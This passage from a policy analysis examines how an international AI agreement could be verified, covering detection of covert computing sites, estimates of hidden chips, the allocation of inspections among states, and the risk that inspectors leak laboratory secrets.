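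| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out | 50 months | 20 months |
| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but cannot be ruled out | 16 months | 6 months |

The smallest sites are the hardest to find, but monitors would have years to find them. The worst case is a large concealed site, because it could use up the margin soonest. With one rival, the detection standard calculated earlier was 75 percent, and monitors would need an 8 percent chance of discovery each month to reach it within 16 months. With five rivals, the standard was 95 percent. If one of the five is the nearer rival, monitors would have 6 months to reach that standard for that rival, which would take a 38 percent chance each month. It is hard for outsiders to judge from public information whether intelligence agencies could achieve either monthly rate.

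Looking for smaller sites also means checking many more of them. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Lowering the limit to 100 kilowatts brings in 10,000 to 30,000, not counting other kinds of building that could hold chips.

Several proposed agreements would set their limits well below what such a search could find. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Two others would require licences for clusters above processing speeds equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Rules like these would have to rely on declarations and records of who bought each chip, and a search from outside could catch only the largest omissions.

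Whether the detection limits become more or less adequate over time depends on what the leader fears. If it fears losing its lead, they become more adequate as its own computing power grows. *AI 2040* has about 100 million H100-equivalents in open research by 2029, and a hidden site with 10,000 would work at 1 percent of that pace. But if the leader fears any state building an AI above some fixed level of danger, the limits become less adequate, because better algorithms keep shrinking the project that inspectors have to find, and better chips fit the same project into a smaller building.

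### How many chips could stay hidden

*AI 2040* assumes a much more thorough search than any outsider could make. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers. The scenario's team expects this to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, similarly report that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

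Public information falls well short of that. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. According to the paper, further tracing will probably leave roughly a million chips, or about 5 percent, unaccounted for. Customer records might well close the gap between 5 percent and 1.5 percent, but companies and governments would have to hand them over.

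Estimates of how many chips a covert project could have differ by more than a factor of ten. The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in an online discussion, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the agreement. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply said this did not yet account for detection. The project in the scenario has only about 500,000.

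The table shows, for each figure, how long the project would need to gain 5 months on a leader that has stopped. These times are calculated from the scenario's world total of 200 million H100-equivalents, half of them in research, and the square-root rule. The scenario does not state them.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Speed, as a share of open research | Time to gain 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
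| Supplement, low end | 200,000 | 4% | 9 years |
| Project in the scenario | 500,000 | 7% | 6 years |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 12% | 3.4 years |
| Supplement, high end | 2.8 million | 17% | 2.5 years |
| 1.5% of all chips | 3 million | 17% | 2.4 years |

Some of the disagreement is about what the percentages measure. Astral Codex Ten first applies the 98.5 percent to all existing chips and then to China's alone. If China held a tenth of the world's chips, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 300,000 H100-equivalents of China's stock, compared with 3 million of the world's. The figures may also come from different versions of the scenario and its supplements, which the team was still correcting in September 2026, according to an explainer by Timewell (2026).

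In the scenario, a project on the missing 1.5 percent is estimated to need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion that gives the cheat a decisive advantage. The times in the table are consistent with that estimate because they concern a 5-month margin, which a leader could lose in three years while remaining safe from defeat for ten.

According to the scenario, its covert project has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and working fast enough to win, so cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing the United States would benefit it even if the covert project failed. The objection seems right, though incomplete. A covert project costs little compared with what a state spends openly on AI, so a low chance of winning may not deter the state, and monitors should expect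 some attempts.

### The weakest check and the least-watched member

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims, and inspectors have to confirm all of them:

1. Each declared use of a large data centre really took place as described.
2. Those declared uses obey the rules.
3. Declared data centres do no large undeclared work.
4. No large data centres exist that nobody has declared.

A cheat will try to get past the weakest of these checks. If the checks on the first three claims each catch 95 percent of violations and the search for undeclared data centres catches 60 percent, the whole system catches about 60 percent, and improving the first three checks to 99 percent would not raise that figure.

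Baker and colleagues note two exceptions. A cheat may accept a greater risk of discovery if the safer route costs too much. It may also commit small violations under several claims at once, each below the limit but together above it. For the second case, they suggest setting the limit for each part at half the limit for the whole, and halving it again whenever a part is divided. With four claims, each limit would be a quarter of the original.

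The same reasoning applies to states as well as checks, but only if the work can move from one state to another. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of violations in each of three states and 50 percent in a fourth. If the four form a coalition, they will put their project in the fourth state, where the chance of catching it is 50 percent. Equal effort in all four states, with an 80 percent chance of detection in each, would be much safer.

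If the four states act separately, unequal monitoring does little extra harm, because the well-watched states cannot hide their work in the poorly watched one. If each state has a 20 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15 percent whether monitoring is equal or unequal. A leader therefore has most reason to fear a poorly watched member when that member might host someone else's chips. Limits on project size also have to be lower for larger coalitions, because four members that each hid a project just under the limit would together have almost four times the permitted amount.

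Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to concentrate AI chips in cooperative states and keep them out of places that are hard to monitor. This would leave inspectors fewer countries to search, but it would also confirm excluded countries' suspicion that the agreement exists to keep them behind.

### Dividing a fixed number of inspections

Suppose each inspection of a cheating state has a 20 percent chance of finding the violation, whatever earlier inspections found. Twelve inspections of that state have a 1 − 0.8¹² = 93 percent chance of finding it. If inspectors divide the 12 equally among four states, each gets three, and the chance of finding a violation in any given cheating state falls to 1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent. Restoring a 93 percent chance in each state would take 48 inspections.

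Dividing the inspections among the states is still better than guessing which one is cheating. If inspectors picked one state at random and spent all 12 visits there, they would have a one-in-four chance of picking the only cheat, and a 23 percent chance overall of catching it. Dividing the visits works better because the first visit to a state adds 20 percentage points to the chance of detection, while the twelfth adds less than 2. If a few visits to a state were useless, for example because inspectors had to see nearly all its large sites before they could account for its chips, it would be better to concentrate on one state chosen by lot, so that every state ran some risk of being inspected.

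If all four states cheat and each is inspected three times, inspectors have a 93 percent chance of catching at least one, although only a 6 percent chance of catching all four.

Mathematicians have studied such choices as inspection games. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define these as models of an inspector checking a party that may have an interest in breaking its obligations. The inspector looks for a scheme of inspections that makes compliance the party's best choice. In *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) study how an inspector should divide fixed resources among several independent parties, and the minimum needed to deter every violation. Their work was motivated by the IAEA's inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hohzaki's *An inspection game with multiple inspectees*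 (2007) extends their two-country model to several countries, each following its own national interest, and has the inspector assign staff to individual facilities. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither the inspector nor any country could do better by changing its plan alone.

The number of inspections a leader in AI needs depends on whether deterrence is enough. In Gan's earlier example, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a 32 percent chance of timely detection. Two inspections per state give a 36 percent chance, so eight would deter four states with those payoffs. Suppose instead that the leader did not trust deterrence and assumed that each state had a 20 percent chance of cheating regardless. To hold its total risk at 5 percent, it would need seven inspections with one rival. With four rivals, it would need 13 in each state, or 52 in all, which is more than seven times as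 many.

States also differ in how tempted they are to cheat. A state that only a 60 percent chance of discovery would deter needs five inspections, while one that a 20 percent chance would deter needs only one. Sending more inspectors to the first state is efficient, but that state will ask why it has been singled out. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a formal, quantified basis for dividing inspections among states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose original conception stressed objectivity. An AI agreement could tie the number of inspections to something every party can count, such as the chips on a state's territory. That would be easier to defend than a list of states the leader distrusts, though it would miss differences in motive.

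### Why the least tolerant party sets the standard

A party joins only if verification is good enough for its own position, even if the others could survive a larger violation. If the agreement has one standard and needs every party's consent, the standard has to satisfy the party that can tolerate the least cheating.

The example below uses three parties, the original closing rate of 0.25 months per month, and a required 90 percent chance of finding a covert project in time.

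| Party | Tolerance (months of lead) | Deadline for detection | Monthly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 months | 11% |
| B | 3 | 12 months | 17% |
| C | 1 | 4 months | 44% |

A and B could accept a system with a 17 percent monthly chance of discovery. If C has to join, the system must be about two and a half times as good, even though C's position is unrelated to theirs. C need not be the leader, since a country in second place with a rival one month behind could be less tolerant of cheating than a leader with a comfortable margin. A government under pressure from its own companies may behave the same way.

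C has this power only if the others need it to join. The United States and China could each prevent an agreement by refusing. A country that controls a vital part of the chip supply might also be able to, but most small states could stay out without ending the talks. C may also exaggerate its needs to block the agreement.

Either better monitoring or a faster response could satisfy C. If a prearranged response let C react a month sooner after detecting a violation, its reserve would shrink by a month and its tolerance would double to 2 months. C would then have 8 months to detect cheating, so a 25 percent monthly chance of detection would be enough. The parties could also tighten checks only on the rival that C fears, if that rival agreed. If all members had to be treated equally, C's standard would have to apply to everyone.

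C's minimum may also be more than another party will accept, as in Gan's model of a pause. Then either C or the other party has to change its position, or the inspections have to reveal less.

### What makes the task easier

States that might cheat can also catch each other. Suppose each party has an independent 10 percent monthly chance of discovering any other party's covert project, and shares what it learns. A project that needs 8 months stays hidden from one watcher 43 percent of the time and from three watchers 8 percent of the time. If each rival has a 20 percent chance of cheating, a leader with one rival faces an 8.6 percent risk that the rival cheats and succeeds. With three rivals that also watch each other, the risk that at least one succeeds is 4.7 percent.

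This result depends on the rivals being good at finding each other's projects. If each rival had only a 1 percent monthly chance of discovering another's project, the leader's risk with three rivals would be 20 percent. The rivals would have to be about two-thirds as good as the leader at finding projects for their added monitoring to offset the added number of possible cheaters. They would also have to use different sources, since three agencies that all depend on the same satellite images would detect little more than one agency would.

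A government that shares intelligence about a site may lose its source if it reveals how it found the site, but if it doesn't, other governments have only its word to go on. A government may also accuse a rival falsely. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally. That would let the United States check what others reported, although other members might not accept its findings as proof.

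Baker and colleagues point out that a host government or cloud company can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory or chips before international inspectors do. If it had a duty to report violations, its silence would suggest it was involved. A state that rents out chips would then have a reason to watch its customers closely.

The chip supply helps verification most, because the number of factories does not grow with the number of countries in an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of the most advanced AI chips made by Taiwan's TSMC at about 90 percent. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors tracking every new chip from these companies would have much the same work with ten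 countries in an agreement as with two. If the tracking worked, they would have to search each country for hidden chips only once, when it joined.

Tracking does not find chips that are already missing, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is a reason to be cautious about relying on sales records. China also makes some AI chips itself, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well as TSMC's.

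States far behind need much less attention. To gain 21 months in five years on a stopped leader with 1 million H100-equivalents in research, the distant rival in the earlier example would need a project of about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the range that monitors might miss. Satellite images and sales records could be enough to find it. If inspectors made nine of 12 visits to the nearest rival and one to each of three distant states, the chance of finding a violation would be 87 percent in the nearest rival and 20 percent in each distant state. But this division makes sense only if the distant states have few chips, since any of them with large data centres could host the nearest rival's project.

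### What each inspector might learn

The risk that inspectors will learn a laboratory's secrets grows with the number of governments that send them. The leader has one foreign team to worry about when there are two parties, and five when there are six parties that all insist on sending their own inspectors.

Suppose each inspection team has a 2 percent chance each year of giving a rival a secret that saves it 3 months. Over five years, the chance of at least one such leak is 10 percent with one team and 40 percent with five. In the original case, one leak would cut the leader's margin, which the inspections were meant to protect, from 5 months to 2, and the deadline for detecting a covert project from 20 months to 8.

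The danger depends on what the inspectors see. Baker and colleagues consider it much less sensitive to declare where chips are than what they do, because declarations of what chips do cover model weights and algorithms. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help an enemy choose targets. Many countries could therefore help count chips, follow sales and look for undeclared sites without learning how to build a better model. Extra teams do the most harm when they have access to laboratories. A single international inspectorate could replace five national ones there, provided the leader and its rivals both trusted its staff.

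Technology might reduce the need for people inside. Baker and colleagues describe Confidential Computing, in which the parties approve a test program in advance and the hardware runs it on the inspected company's encrypted data, releasing only a small result such as "pass" or "fail". Sharing that result with five governments is as safe as sharing it with one. The UK's AI Security Institute has used an early version to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect existing versions to be hackable, and each additional government would want to examine the equipment for itself before trusting it.

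Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first verification hardware would cost several billion dollars and that verification would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten says the technology would take one or two years to prepare, which is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart were in 2024.

*AI 2040* avoids much of the problem by making AI research public, which leaves inspectors little to steal. The participant in the AI Futures Project discussion who preferred secrecy would have placed Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Both governments could then secretly run any extremely efficient algorithm that either discovered, and if six governments sent inspectors, all six could do so. But if research is made public, a leader whose lead came from better methods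 would give it up on the day the agreement began.
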